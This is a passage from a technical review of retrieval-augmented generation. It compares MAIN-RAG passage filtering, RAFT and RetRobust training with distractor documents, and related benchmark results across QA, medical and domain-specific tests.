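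| Reader and test | Plain RAG | MAIN-RAG | Reversed order | Relaxed cut-off (n = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 69.4 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 55.5 | 58.9 | 53.5 | 58.4 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 57.1 | 58.9 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 73.1 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, PopQA | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 55.6 | 61.9 | 60.7 | 57.2 |

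For Mistral on PopQA, the order of the passages matters most. Reversing it lowers the score by 5.4 points, from 3.4 points above plain RAG to 2 points below. Relaxing the cut-off lowers the score by only 0.5 points. The judge seems to help here mainly by putting good passages first, and perhaps by removing the very worst.

For Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge, filtering matters most. Relaxing the cut-off loses 4.7 of the 6.3 points, while reversing the order loses 1.2. This is the case in which plain retrieval did harm, so it makes sense that removing passages helped. On TriviaQA and PopQA, Llama 3 did as well or slightly better with the relaxed cut-off.

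Neither experiment completely separates the effect of filtering from the effect of reordering. Plain RAG keeps the retriever's order, which is better than the reverse of the judge's order, so the drop in performance from reversing the judge's order overstates the gain from reordering. The missing comparisons are one using all twenty passages in the judge's order and one using only the surviving passages in the retriever's order.

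*InfoGain-RAG* (2025), a different system, provides something close to the first comparison. It trains a reranker to estimate how much each passage helps, and reports TriviaQA results with and without a filter. Across six readers, reranking alone beat plain RAG by 12.7 to 15.7 points, and filtering added another 1.1 to 3.6. The reranker may also bring up gold passages from further down the list, so its gain may not come only from reordering. Even so, filtering accounts for the smaller part of the improvement here too.

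### Comparison with Self-RAG

Chang and colleagues also compare MAIN-RAG with Self-RAG, a version of Llama-2-7B trained to decide when to retrieve and to critique both the passages and its own answers. Self-RAG does this by producing special "reflection tokens" as it writes. MAIN-RAG with Mistral-7B beats Self-RAG on TriviaQA and PopQA but does much worse on ARC-Challenge.

This comparison is weak evidence on training versus filtering, because the underlying models differ. Mistral-7B with plain, unfiltered RAG already beats Self-RAG on TriviaQA and PopQA. A fairer comparison would use the same base model throughout. The paper has no MAIN-RAG result for Llama-2-7B, but Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a successor with that model in *MASS-RAG*. The successor also needs no training. It uses separate prompts to summarise the passages, copy out the relevant sentences and reason over them,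 then combines the results.

| System | Base model | TriviaQA | PopQA | ARC-Challenge | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | Llama-2-7B | 68.9 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuned on Self-RAG's data, without passages or reflection tokens | Llama-2-7B | 57.3 | 48.7 | 65.8 | 31.0 |
| Self-RAG | Llama-2-7B | 66.4 | 54.9 | 67.3 | 30.0 |
| MASS-RAG | Llama-2-7B | 68.6 | 57.8 | 72.2 | 36.2 |
| Plain RAG | Mistral-7B | 69.4 | 55.5 | 57.1 | 32.4 |
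| MAIN-RAG | Mistral-7B | 71.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 35.7 |

With the same base model, Self-RAG beats plain RAG by 16.3 points on ARC-Challenge. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with no passages or reflection tokens, gives 14.8 of those points. Most of Self-RAG's advantage on this test therefore does not come from learning to judge passages. The fine-tuned models may be better at answering multiple-choice questions in the expected way.

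MASS-RAG beats Self-RAG on all four tests in the table, so a system can match this kind of training with prompts alone, at least for an old and small model. But its prompts rewrite the evidence as well as filter it, so the result doesn't show that filtering alone would be enough. Xiao and colleagues also report that, with Llama-3-8B, MASS-RAG scored 78.7% on ARC-Challenge and MAIN-RAG scored 61.9%. They took the MAIN-RAG figure from the original paper rather than rerunning the system, so differences in prompting could explain part of the gap. With the newer Qwen3-8B, MASS-RAG improved on plain RAG by only 0.9 to 2.1 points on the same four tests.

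### Later tests

A separate group, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026), tested the MAIN-RAG filter in *HYPER* as a baseline for their own method. They implemented it with the mean cut-off, gave it 15 textbook passages per question, and ran it with four newer readers on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and MMLU-Med.

| Reader | MedQA, no retrieval | Plain RAG | MAIN-RAG | MMLU-Med, no retrieval | Plain RAG | MAIN-RAG |
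|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0 | 55.6 | 58.1 | 66.3 | 64.5 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.0 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 82.9 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 84.1 | 82.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

Averaged across the four readers, the filter raised accuracy from 69.1% to 69.7% on MedQA and from 77.5% to 78.4% on MMLU-Med. Nearly all of the gain came from the smallest reader, which improved by 2.5 and 3.3 points. Accuracy for the other three changed by at most 0.4 points in either direction.

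Plain retrieval lowered accuracy for every reader on both tests, and MAIN-RAG recovered little of the loss, possibly because of its mean cut-off. GPT-4.1, judging the retrieved text, found no useful set of passages for 70% of the MedQA questions even before filtering. For those questions, it would usually be best to give the reader no passages, which MAIN-RAG can't do. Across the ten methods in the study, readers given passages that GPT-4.1 judged not useful scored 5.7 points lower on MedQA than they did on the same questions without retrieval.

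The filter also discarded some useful evidence. Averaged over both tests, the share of questions whose passages settled the answer rose slightly, from 14.3% to 15.1%, but the share whose passages helped without settling it fell from 25.1% to 22.6%. The HYPER researchers suggest that medical questions often depend on several partial clues that each look weak alone. A judge that reads one passage at a time is likely to discard such clues. Their method writes better search queries instead of filtering the results, and averaged 75.0% on MedQA and 81.1% on MMLU-Med.

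Filtering may reduce unsupported claims more than it raises accuracy. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on RAGTruth, a benchmark for detecting claims that the evidence does not support. With Qwen3-8B, 53.1% of answers from a fine-tuned plain RAG system contained such claims, compared with 40.3% of answers from MAIN-RAG. MAIN-RAG's average accuracy over three tests was only 0.6 points higher. But the paper's version of MAIN-RAG used supervised training, so these results can't be credited to the training-free filter.

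### Cost

For N passages, MAIN-RAG makes 2N + 1 model calls: N for the predictor, N for the judge and one for the final answer. With twenty passages, that is up to 41 calls, compared with one for plain RAG. The calls within each stage can run at the same time, and most produce only a few words (the judge needs just one token), so the wait increases much less than the number of calls.

In the HYPER study, MAIN-RAG took 411.5 seconds to process 1,273 MedQA questions with Qwen3-4B on one powerful GPU, about 15% longer than plain RAG's 356.3. The questions were run in large batches, and both times include loading the models and searching the collection, so a single user's question could slow down by more than 15%. The cost could also rise by more than 15% on a service that charges by the token, because the predictor and the judge each process every passage before the reader receives any, and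 the judge's instructions alone are about 130 words, longer than many of the passages. Like UDCG, MAIN-RAG needs access to token probabilities.

Whether the filter is worth the extra calls depends on the reader model. In these tests, it best suits a small model that retrieval often misleads, such as Llama-3.2-3B, for which the extra calls also take little compute. For Qwen3-30B, the same 30 extra calls per question added 0.1 to 0.2 points, and answering without retrieval would have taken less compute and been more accurate.

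## RAFT: training the reader with distractor documents

MAIN-RAG is designed to keep misleading passages away from the reader, while RAFT trains the reader to answer correctly when such passages are in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues introduced RAFT in 2024 and compared it to preparing for an open-book exam. Ordinary RAG is like taking the exam without studying, and fine-tuning on questions and answers alone is like studying without opening the book. RAFT is like practicing with the book open, including pages that don't help. It is meant for a fixed collection that the developer has before training, such as a company's documents or the manuals for a code library.

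### One training example

One of the paper's examples asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The answer, Delhi, depends on two gold passages. One connects the family with the Oberoi Group, and the other states that the group is "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi". The prompt also contains a distractor about a hotel in Jakarta run by the Ritz-Carlton company, so a careless reader could answer "Jakarta".

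GPT-4 receives the question, the passages and the correct answer, and writes an explanation of how the passages lead to that answer. This explanation is the target answer that the reader learns to reproduce. For this question, GPT-4 quotes the sentence about the family, then the sentence about the head office, and concludes with "Delhi". Special markers show where each quotation starts and ends.

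The reader then goes through supervised fine-tuning on many such examples. If y is the target answer, q the question and the d's the passages, training lowers

loss = −Σ_t log p(y_t | q, d_1, …, d_k, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with no separate penalty for using a distractor. The reader learns to ignore distractors only because the target answers never draw on them. Much of this learning probably happens at the start of each quotation, where the reader chooses which passage to copy. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to the first word of the Delhi sentence and 0.3 to the first word of the Jakarta passage. The loss at that point is 0.51, and training reduces it by moving probability towards the Delhi sentence. The reader has already copied the word "Delhi" before it writes its final answer, so there is little left to learn from that word.

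### Examples without the gold passage

For a fraction P of the questions, the prompt contains the gold passage and some distractors. For the rest, the developer removes the gold passage but keeps the target answer:

- Share P: question + gold passage + distractors → answer
- Share 1 − P: question + distractors → the same answer

The examples without a gold passage teach the reader to answer from stored knowledge, not to decline when the evidence is missing. If the Delhi sentence is gone and the target is still "Delhi", the reader can lower its loss only by learning the fact. Zhang and colleagues intend this, and describe it as "compelling the model to memorize answers instead of deriving them from the context". If the target also keeps its quotations, the reader learns to quote a passage that isn't in its prompt.

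To teach a model to decline, a developer has to change the target answers. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) leave out the gold passage for 30% of their training questions. GPT-4o-mini writes the target answers, with instructions to use only the supplied documents and to state when those documents do not settle the question. The notation for the two groups of examples is almost identical to RAFT's, but the examples without gold passages teach the opposite behaviour.

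Shi, Kazda and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT*, tested RAFT at IBM with Llama-3.1-8B, using documents about chip-design software. Their training prompts contained the top ten search results, which did not always include the source of the answer. After training, they tested the trained and untrained models on 100 of the training questions, with every retrieved chunk from the source document removed. They instructed both models to say when the documents were insufficient. The untrained model did so for 6 questions and the trained model for none. The trained model's answers were also slightly closer to the reference answers than the untrained model's, which suggests some memorisation.

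The researchers then added training examples with the source removed and "I don't know" as the target.

| Model | "I don't know", source removed | "I don't know", normal search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 6 | 0 |
| RAFT-style training | 0 | 0 |
| Reusing 10% of examples with "I don't know" targets | 64 | 8 |
| Reusing 20% of examples with "I don't know" targets | 70 | 12 |

Each column covers 100 questions. Some refusals in the last column may be justified, since a normal search can also miss the source.

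Memorisation affects security as well as accuracy. IBM's system withholds documents from employees who lack access to them, but a reader that has memorised those documents could still reveal their contents. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend using RAFT only on non-sensitive data, or training a separate model for each group of users.

A model that never declines to answer after training on noisy passages may not have been able to decline before it. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on questions whose answers were in neither the passages nor the model's stored knowledge. Neither model ever declined, before or after training with two methods for resisting noise. Sun and colleagues use "RAFT" for this whole family of methods, so their results are not for Zhang and colleagues' exact recipe. When they trained the 7B model further with "I don't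 know" as the preferred response to unanswerable questions, it declined 65.0% of them, but its accuracy on questions it could have answered from the passages or from memory fell from 70.2% to 63.7%.

*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that accepts answers from either retrieved passages or stored knowledge, shows a larger drawback for Trust-Align, another method for teaching models to decline. Training raised a 7B model's rate of correct refusals from 57.0% to 89.7%, but the model then attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions. Trust-Align teaches a model to decline whenever the passages lack the answer, so the benchmark counts as failures some refusals that Trust-Align treats as correct.

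### The 2024 results

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and tested it on five datasets. One is HotpotQA and another is PubMed, which contains yes-or-no questions about medical research. The other three require a line of code that loads a suitable machine-learning model from the Hugging Face, Torch Hub or TensorFlow Hub catalogue. All scores are percentages.

| System | PubMed | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
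|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with RAG | 71.60 | 41.5 | 29.08 | 60.21 | 65.59 |
| Llama-2-7B, no passages | 56.5 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B with RAG | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.43 | 8.60 | 43.06 |
| Question-answer fine-tuning, no passages | 59.7 | 6.38 | 61.06 | 84.94 | 86.56 |
| Question-answer fine-tuning with RAG | 71.6 | 4.41 | 42.59 | 82.80 | 60.29 |
| RAFT without reasoning in the answers | 68.30 | 25.62 | 59.07 | 86.56 | 83.21 |
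| RAFT with reasoning in the answers | 73.30 | 35.28 | 74.00 | 84.95 | 86.86 |

RAFT scores highest on three of the five datasets. GPT-3.5 without any fine-tuning beats it by about six points on HotpotQA, and the version of RAFT without reasoning beats it on Torch Hub. These models are old, and the figures don't show how well a current one would do.

The paper reports gains of up to 35.25 points on HotpotQA and 76.35 on Torch Hub over Llama-2-7B with RAG. These gains reflect every change made in training, so they don't show how much training with distractors contributed.

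### What the gains came from

Some of the gain came from learning the expected answer format. Llama-2-7B's score of 0.03% on HotpotQA can't reflect its reading ability, since Llama 2 answered more than half of the Natural Questions correctly when Cuconasu and colleagues gave it the gold passage. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to a mismatch in answering style. Any fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers would help correct that mismatch, with or without distractors.

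Domain knowledge also accounts for a large part of RAFT's performance, especially on the code catalogues. On Torch Hub, RAFT scored 84.95%, and the model fine-tuned without passages scored 84.94% with no documents in its prompt. The Torch Hub scores are all consistent with a test of 186 questions, so both models probably answered 158 correctly and the difference is due to rounding. On TensorFlow Hub, the gap is 0.3 points. A model can evidently learn enough about these catalogues from questions and answers that adding documents barely changes its score.

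Training on the GPT-4-written reasoning raised scores by 14.9 points on Hugging Face, 9.7 on HotpotQA, 5.0 on PubMed and 3.7 on TensorFlow Hub, but lowered them by 1.6 on Torch Hub. Zhang and colleagues suggest that short answers let the model overfit, while written reasoning guides it to the answer. The reasoning also lets a small model learn from the output of a much stronger one. The paper doesn't include a model trained on the same reasoning without passages, so we can't tell how much of RAFT's lead over question-answer fine-tuning would remain if both were trained on GPT-4's reasoning.

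RAFT's reasoning can be unsound even when its answer is correct. In one HotpotQA example, the models had to name the screenwriter credited on *Evolution* who also worked on a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The model fine-tuned without passages named a film, *The Family Man*. RAFT correctly named David Weissman, but its explanation treats *Evolution* as the film with Cage and Leoni, although the passage gives that cast for *The Family Man*.

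The two middle rows of the comparison, question-answer fine-tuning with RAG and RAFT without reasoning, come closest to showing the effect of training with passages. RAFT without reasoning scored higher by 22.9 points on TensorFlow Hub, 21.2 on HotpotQA, 16.5 on Hugging Face and 3.8 on Torch Hub, but 3.3 points lower on PubMed. However, adding documents had hurt the question-answer model on every dataset except PubMed. On Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, RAFT without reasoning scored slightly below the question-answer model without documents, so training with passages mostly recovered the points lost by adding them. HotpotQA was the only dataset where it brought a large improvement over question-answer fine-tuning both with and without documents.

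Even the 21-point gain on HotpotQA may come from practice at reading passages rather than from learning to resist distractors. Fine-tuning on questions and answers alone gives a reader no practice at finding answers in passages, which a single gold passage per question could provide. To isolate the effect of distractors, a researcher has to compare two readers trained with passages in their prompts, one with distractors and one without.

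### Varying the number of distractors

Zhang and colleagues trained readers on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, using the gold passage with different numbers of distractors, including none. They tested each reader on the top three passages from a retriever. Training on the gold passage alone often gave worse results than adding distractors. The best number of distractors was three for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA, all fewer than the four in the paper's standard recipe.

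These experiments are the only ones in the paper that directly test training with distractors, but they also change the number of passages in each training prompt. The test prompts contain three passages, so a reader trained on three could outperform one trained on a single passage partly because its training prompts matched the test format. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) suggests that this happens. In its tests, Llama-2-7B averaged 39.3 after training on one gold passage, 42.5 with two gold passages and one random passage, and 43.8 with three random passages and no gold. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of passages from one to three, and replacing the gold passages with random ones added only 1.3 points. The best training data contained no gold passages, so its advantage can't come from teaching the reader to pick the gold passage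 out of a list.

A better control would keep the number of passages fixed and vary only how misleading the distractors are. For example, one reader could train on a gold passage with four harmless passages, and another on the same gold passage with four passages that name a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of passages at test time. Readers trained with distractors handled this variation better than readers trained only on gold passages. This is closer to a robustness gain, because it shows how accuracy changes as passages are added. But the extra passages came from a retriever, so they may have included more evidence as well as more distractors.

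### The choice of P

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied P, the fraction of training questions with the gold passage present. Across Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the best value was 40%, 60% or 100% depending on the dataset, so for at least one of them it was best never to remove the gold passage. They also say that 80% appears to help, but the results don't support any single value for all datasets.

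Every test prompt in this experiment contained the gold passage and four distractors, so the results apply only when the search succeeds. A reader trained at P = 40% has often been trained to answer without the gold passage, but the experiment doesn't show whether this leads to more correct answers from memory or more false ones when the search fails. It is also unclear why removing the gold passage from some training prompts would help a reader that always has it in the test. Perhaps the reader memorises more facts about the domain, which help it recognise the right answer in the prompt.

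Another limit of the experiments, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that they all train and test the reader on the same domain, because RAFT aims to answer questions about a known set of documents. Good results could therefore come from a general skill at ignoring distractors or from familiarity with the documents and the style of question. A developer whose collection often changes needs the general skill, and has to test for it on documents the reader did not see in training.

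### Later tests under the same name

Later researchers use the name "RAFT" for different training data. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, for example, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) add the top search results to each training question without checking that they include a gold passage.

| Study | Passages in each training prompt | Gold passage | Target answer |
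|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Usually one gold and four distractors | Present for a fraction P | Reasoning written by GPT-4 |
| Sobhan and Haque | One gold and two random distractors | Always present | Reasoning written by Qwen-2.5-32B |
| Shi and colleagues | Top ten search results | Not guaranteed | Edited expert answers and answers written by DeepSeek-V3 |
| Deußer and colleagues | Four, including three or four distractors | Present for 70% | Reasoning by GPT-4o-mini, which may decline |
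| Hwang and colleagues | Top four search results | Not guaranteed | Reasoning written by Gemini 3 Flash |

Another early study, *A Comparison of LLM Fine-tuning Methods and Evaluation Metrics* (Meyer, Singh and colleagues, 2024), treated RAFT and QLoRA as alternatives for a travel chatbot and found that RAFT did better. But they are different kinds of method. RAFT prepares training data, while QLoRA reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a model, so a developer can use both together, as Deußer and colleagues do. Meyer and colleagues also prepared the training data differently for each method, so their result doesn't show what the distractors contributed.

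Deußer and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Teuken-7B and Gemma-2-2B, on questions about Abu Dhabi's financial rulebooks, using only 150 to 200 examples for each collection. The distractors came from the researchers' own retriever, so the training data contained the kinds of retrieval mistakes the models would encounter in use. All three models improved on RePASs, which measures how well an answer agrees with the retrieved passages and covers the obligations in them. The weakest model improved most.

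This is weak evidence of better reading, because a model that received no passages scored within 0.011 of the full system. Its answers cited nothing and misstated some obligations, but this barely lowered its RePASs score. The improvement also did not carry over to questions about Australian case law. The models seem to have learned a way of answering that suits the Abu Dhabi rulebooks and the RePASs metric, and the experiment can't show whether they also got better at ignoring the wrong rule.

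Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B on the same teacher-written reasoning with and without passages, a comparison the 2024 paper lacks. They trained on 3,577 questions from the US licensing exam for nuclear reactor operators and tested on 697 others. They split the handbooks for retrieval either into chunks of equal length or by section.

| Training | No passages in test | Equal-length chunks | Chunks by section |
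|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 62.3 | 64.6 |
| Reasoning, no passages | 75.6 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
| Reasoning with passages, called RAFT | not tested | 77.5 | 75.5 |

Training with passages lowered accuracy by 2.3 and 2.2 points, or about 16 and 15 questions. The drops were small but occurred for both reactor types and both ways of splitting the handbooks. With chunks by section, the reader trained with passages scored about the same as the reader fine-tuned without them did when tested without passages. In the 2024 results, adding documents usually hurt a reader fine-tuned without them, but here it helped. The newer model and the written reasoning may both have contributed, since the 2024 baseline had learned to give only answers.

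Hwang and colleagues suggest that mismatched training examples caused the deficit. Gemini wrote the reasoning in those examples from three passages found by one retriever, while Gemma trained on it with four passages found by another. Gemma may therefore have learned to assert facts that its own passages did not contain, much as a reader does from RAFT's examples without gold passages. The researchers have not yet measured how often the two sets of passages differed. They also note that the handbooks are reliable and closely matched to the exam, so resistance to distractors may have had little value. The result is a reason not to assume that training with passages always helps, but it doesn't test Zhang and colleagues' recipe, which guarantees a mix of gold passages and distractors.

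In *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025) report both clean and noisy results, so we can estimate a robustness gain. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on 450,000 general questions, each with five retrieved passages. In some versions, they replaced the lowest-ranked passages with random ones. They also compared training on the datasets' short answers with training on fuller answers that Mistral-7B wrote from the same passages.

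For the noisy test, they replaced four of the five retrieved passages with random ones and reported accuracy as a fraction of accuracy with the original five. Multiplying that fraction by the original accuracy gives the approximate noisy scores below. The general tests are Natural Questions and PopQA, and the others cover medicine, technical support and finance.

| Training | General, clean | General, noisy | Loss | Other domains, clean | Other domains, noisy | Loss |
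|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 51 | 2 | 58 | 51 | 7 |
| Short answers | 65 | 54 | 11 | 49 | 45 | 4 |
| Short answers, random distractors | 61 | 57 | 4 | 48 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral's answers | 64 | 56 | 8 | 63 | 52 | 11 |
| Mistral's answers, random distractors | 60 | 59 | 1 | 61 | 57 | 4 |

Training with random distractors made the reader more robust to them. With short answers on the general tests, the accuracy lost to distractors fell from 11 points to 4. Accuracy with distractors rose by only 3 points because accuracy without them fell by 4. Much of the 7-point robustness gain also made up for a weakness that fine-tuning had introduced, since the untrained model lost only 2 points to the same distractors. With Mistral's answers, the robustness gain was about 7 points on both groups of tests, so resistance to random distractors carried over to new domains.

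Part of the loss may come from missing evidence, as in other tests that replace retrieved passages. The comparison also lacks a reader trained only on gold passages. The readers trained without random distractors still saw ordinary retrieval mistakes, so the experiment tests the effect of replacing some retrieved text with random text.

The form of the target answers affected ordinary accuracy more than the distractors did. Across all the domains that Misrahi and colleagues tested, training on answers generated by Mistral instead of short answers raised average accuracy from 50% to 58%. Adding random distractors lowered accuracy by one to four points in all five groups of domains, with either kind of answer. The effect of answer form fits the 2024 results, in which written reasoning accounted for much of the gain on several datasets.

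The robustness gain did not reliably extend to other kinds of noise. When Misrahi and colleagues gave the reader 20 retrieved passages instead of 5, the version trained on Mistral's answers and random distractors kept 91% of its accuracy on both groups of tests. The version trained on Mistral's answers alone kept 95% on one and 96% on the other. The extra passages came from a search, so they were probably on topic and harder to dismiss than random text. A reader that has learned to skip a medical abstract when answering a question about films can still fail to reject a passage that names the wrong film.

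## Choosing the distractors to train on

Misrahi and colleagues trained their reader with random passages, and it mostly learned to ignore random passages. To teach a reader to reject a passage that names the wrong film, a developer probably has to put such passages in the training prompts. For the question about "On the Road Again", the developer could use:

- a random passage, such as the history of Android. It costs nothing and hardly ever contains the answer, but it is also easy to dismiss.
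- a lower-ranked search result, perhaps about country music in general.
- a top-ranked search result that lacks the answer, such as a passage about another Willie Nelson song. The reader will face mistakes like this in use, but some of these passages may support the answer in words that an automatic check misses.
- a passage that a language model writes to mislead, such as the *Smokey* passage. It can offer a wrong answer even when nothing in the collection does, but it may not resemble anything a search would return.

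### RetRobust: mixing good and bad passages

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-13B to produce RetRobust. Each retrieval step supplied one passage. With equal probability, it was the top Google result from Wikipedia, the lowest-ranked result returned (ninth on average), or the top result for a different question. The training target was always the correct answer.

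The researchers trained on only 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and about 1,500 examples from each of two sets of multi-step questions. Training took at most three and a half hours on one GPU.

Many of the prompts lacked the answer, so training could have taught the reader model to make up answers. To reduce this risk, the researchers dropped any Natural Questions item that GPT-3 could not answer. They acknowledge that this check is imperfect, because Llama-2-13B may be unable to answer some questions that the much larger GPT-3 can.

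They also trained one reader without passages and another on only the top results, a control that RAFT's main comparison lacks. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need common sense, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros.

| Test set and passage | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | RetRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
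| Natural Questions, low-ranked | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Natural Questions, random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, top result | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, low-ranked | 40.8 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, random | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA, top result | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| StrategyQA, low-ranked | 66.6 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| StrategyQA, random | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

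Compared with training on top results only, training on the mixture raised the average score by 0.2 points when tested with top results, 0.4 with low-ranked results and 3.2 with random passages. On Natural Questions, it lowered the score by 0.6 points with top results and 0.3 with low-ranked results, both within the variation between training runs. The clear gain is therefore with random passages, which a working search engine seldom returns. With a random passage in the prompt, RetRobust scored almost the same as a reader trained and tested without passages (34.1, 42.2 and 69.8 on the three sets), so it had learned to ignore unrelated passages.

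The low-ranked passages may have added little because some top results also lack the answer, so the control reader had already trained on related passages without it. Related passages also seem to cause errors by giving the reader a wrong answer to copy, whereas random ones often disrupt its answer without supplying another. Yoran and colleagues examined Natural Questions items that the untrained model got right without a passage and wrong with one. The passage contained 77% of the wrong answers when it was low-ranked, but only 37% when it was random.

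A reader trained only on good evidence can learn to rely on any passage it is given. When the researchers gave Llama-2-13B, without fine-tuning, worked examples that all included top search results, its accuracy on Natural Questions with a random passage was 17.2%, compared with 28.2% when the examples had no passages. *TriageRAG* (2026) reports a similar effect from fine-tuning in specialised domains. Where the retriever often failed to find the evidence, readers trained only on prompts that contained it did worse than a model without retrieval. Readers trained on a mixture, with the evidence missing from some prompts, scored within a point of that model or higher.

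Yoran and colleagues also tried a filter that doesn't require training the reader. The system answers with and without the passage, and uses the answer based on the passage only if a small model judges that the passage supports it. On Natural Questions, this raised accuracy with random passages from 22.0% to 29.4%, but lowered it with top results from 40.6% to 37.0%, because the filter also rejected useful passages. Fine-tuning the reader largely avoided the drop in accuracy with top results.

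### Why stronger retrievers supply harder distractors

The wrong passages e5 retrieves lower accuracy more than BM25's do, although e5 is the better retriever. It found a relevant passage in its top 40 for 90% of the questions, compared with 73% for BM25.

To show why e5's mistakes do more harm than BM25's, Jin and colleagues list the top five wrong passages from each retriever for the question "The south west wind blows across Nigeria between?", whose reference answer is "Till September". All five from e5 concern Nigeria's geography or climate. One says the wind arrives in the south in February and reaches the north in June, and a careless reader could mistake either month for part of the answer. BM25's five include passages on the Gulf Stream and the climate of the United Kingdom, and the researchers class only two of the five as related to the question. None of five randomly chosen passages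 is related.

This is a single example, but it fits the broader pattern Lee and colleagues found, in which reasoning models wrote longer chains of reasoning and answered less accurately as distractors became more similar to the question.

The Nigerian example also shows how a useful passage can end up among the distractors. BM25's first result, about the Oron people, mentions a wet season that ends in September and south-west winds that bring heavy rain. Jin and colleagues label it "Not Related", and their filter let it through because it doesn't contain the exact words of the reference answer. But it comes close to supporting that answer. Training a reader to ignore passages like this one teaches it to ignore evidence, so a check for matching words is not enough.

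When training a long-context reader, it may be enough to mix a few hard distractors with many easy ones, though the evidence here comes from an experiment that didn't involve training. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of hard distractors in prompts given to Qwen2.5-7B, using random Wikipedia passages as the other distractors. In prompts of 128,000 tokens, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 82.5% with no hard distractors to 66.0% when 10% of the distractors were hard, and was 65.5% when 80% were. In prompts of 4,000 tokens, the first 10% made no real difference. Judging by the scores, the test seems to have had 200 questions, so gaps of two or three points mean little, but the early drop in long prompts is much larger.

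### Training on retrieved lists, with and without reasoning

The simplest way to train on realistic distractors is to use everything the retriever returns. Jin and colleagues paired each training question with the top 40 passages from the e5 retriever, good and bad, and used the correct answer as the target. Their 50,000 examples were split equally among Natural Questions, a conversation set, a fact-checking set and the MMLU exam. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro, then tested them on nine other datasets.

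The trained readers beat the ordinary chat versions of the same models, and their accuracy generally fell less as the number of passages grew. This suggests some robustness, but the study did not train a reader on lists without distractors for comparison. The other baseline was trained only on question-answer pairs and tested without passages, so the comparison with it also measures the benefit of retrieval.

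The researchers then added explicit reasoning about relevance. For each training question, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a paragraph identifying the useful passages and explaining how they led to the answer. The reader learned to write such a paragraph before answering. When asked which English chemist discovered the most elements, the chat version of Gemma answered William Hyde Wollaston, and the reader trained on lists alone answered William Ramsay. The reader trained with reasoning picked out the second of the 40 passages, which credits Humphry Davy with nine elements, and correctly answered Davy.

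The paper reports that training with reasoning consistently worked better than training with lists alone, but it gives this comparison only in charts, so the size of the gain is hard to state. Some of the gain may not come from judging relevance. The readers trained with reasoning could write up to 256 tokens per question, against 32 for the others, and they learned from the output of a stronger model, Gemini. When no passage fitted the answer, Gemini was told to explain the answer from its own knowledge, so the reader also practised answering from memory.

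The paper does give exact figures for the amount of training data, using lists without reasoning. The table shows Gemma's accuracy on Natural Questions.

| Passages in the test prompt | 5,000 examples | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| 40 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| Drop from 10 to 40 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Going from 5,000 to 200,000 training examples raised accuracy by 3.4 points with 10 passages and by 4.0 with 40. The extra data therefore mostly improved accuracy in general. It made the model only slightly more robust to added passages, reducing the drop they cause by 0.7 points.

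In another experiment, the researchers added the 50,000 examples to a general set of 200,000 conversations. Accuracy rose from 56.9% to 60.3% on Natural Questions and from 71.6% to 74.8% on TriviaQA. But the score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of ten, fell from 5.9 to 5.6.

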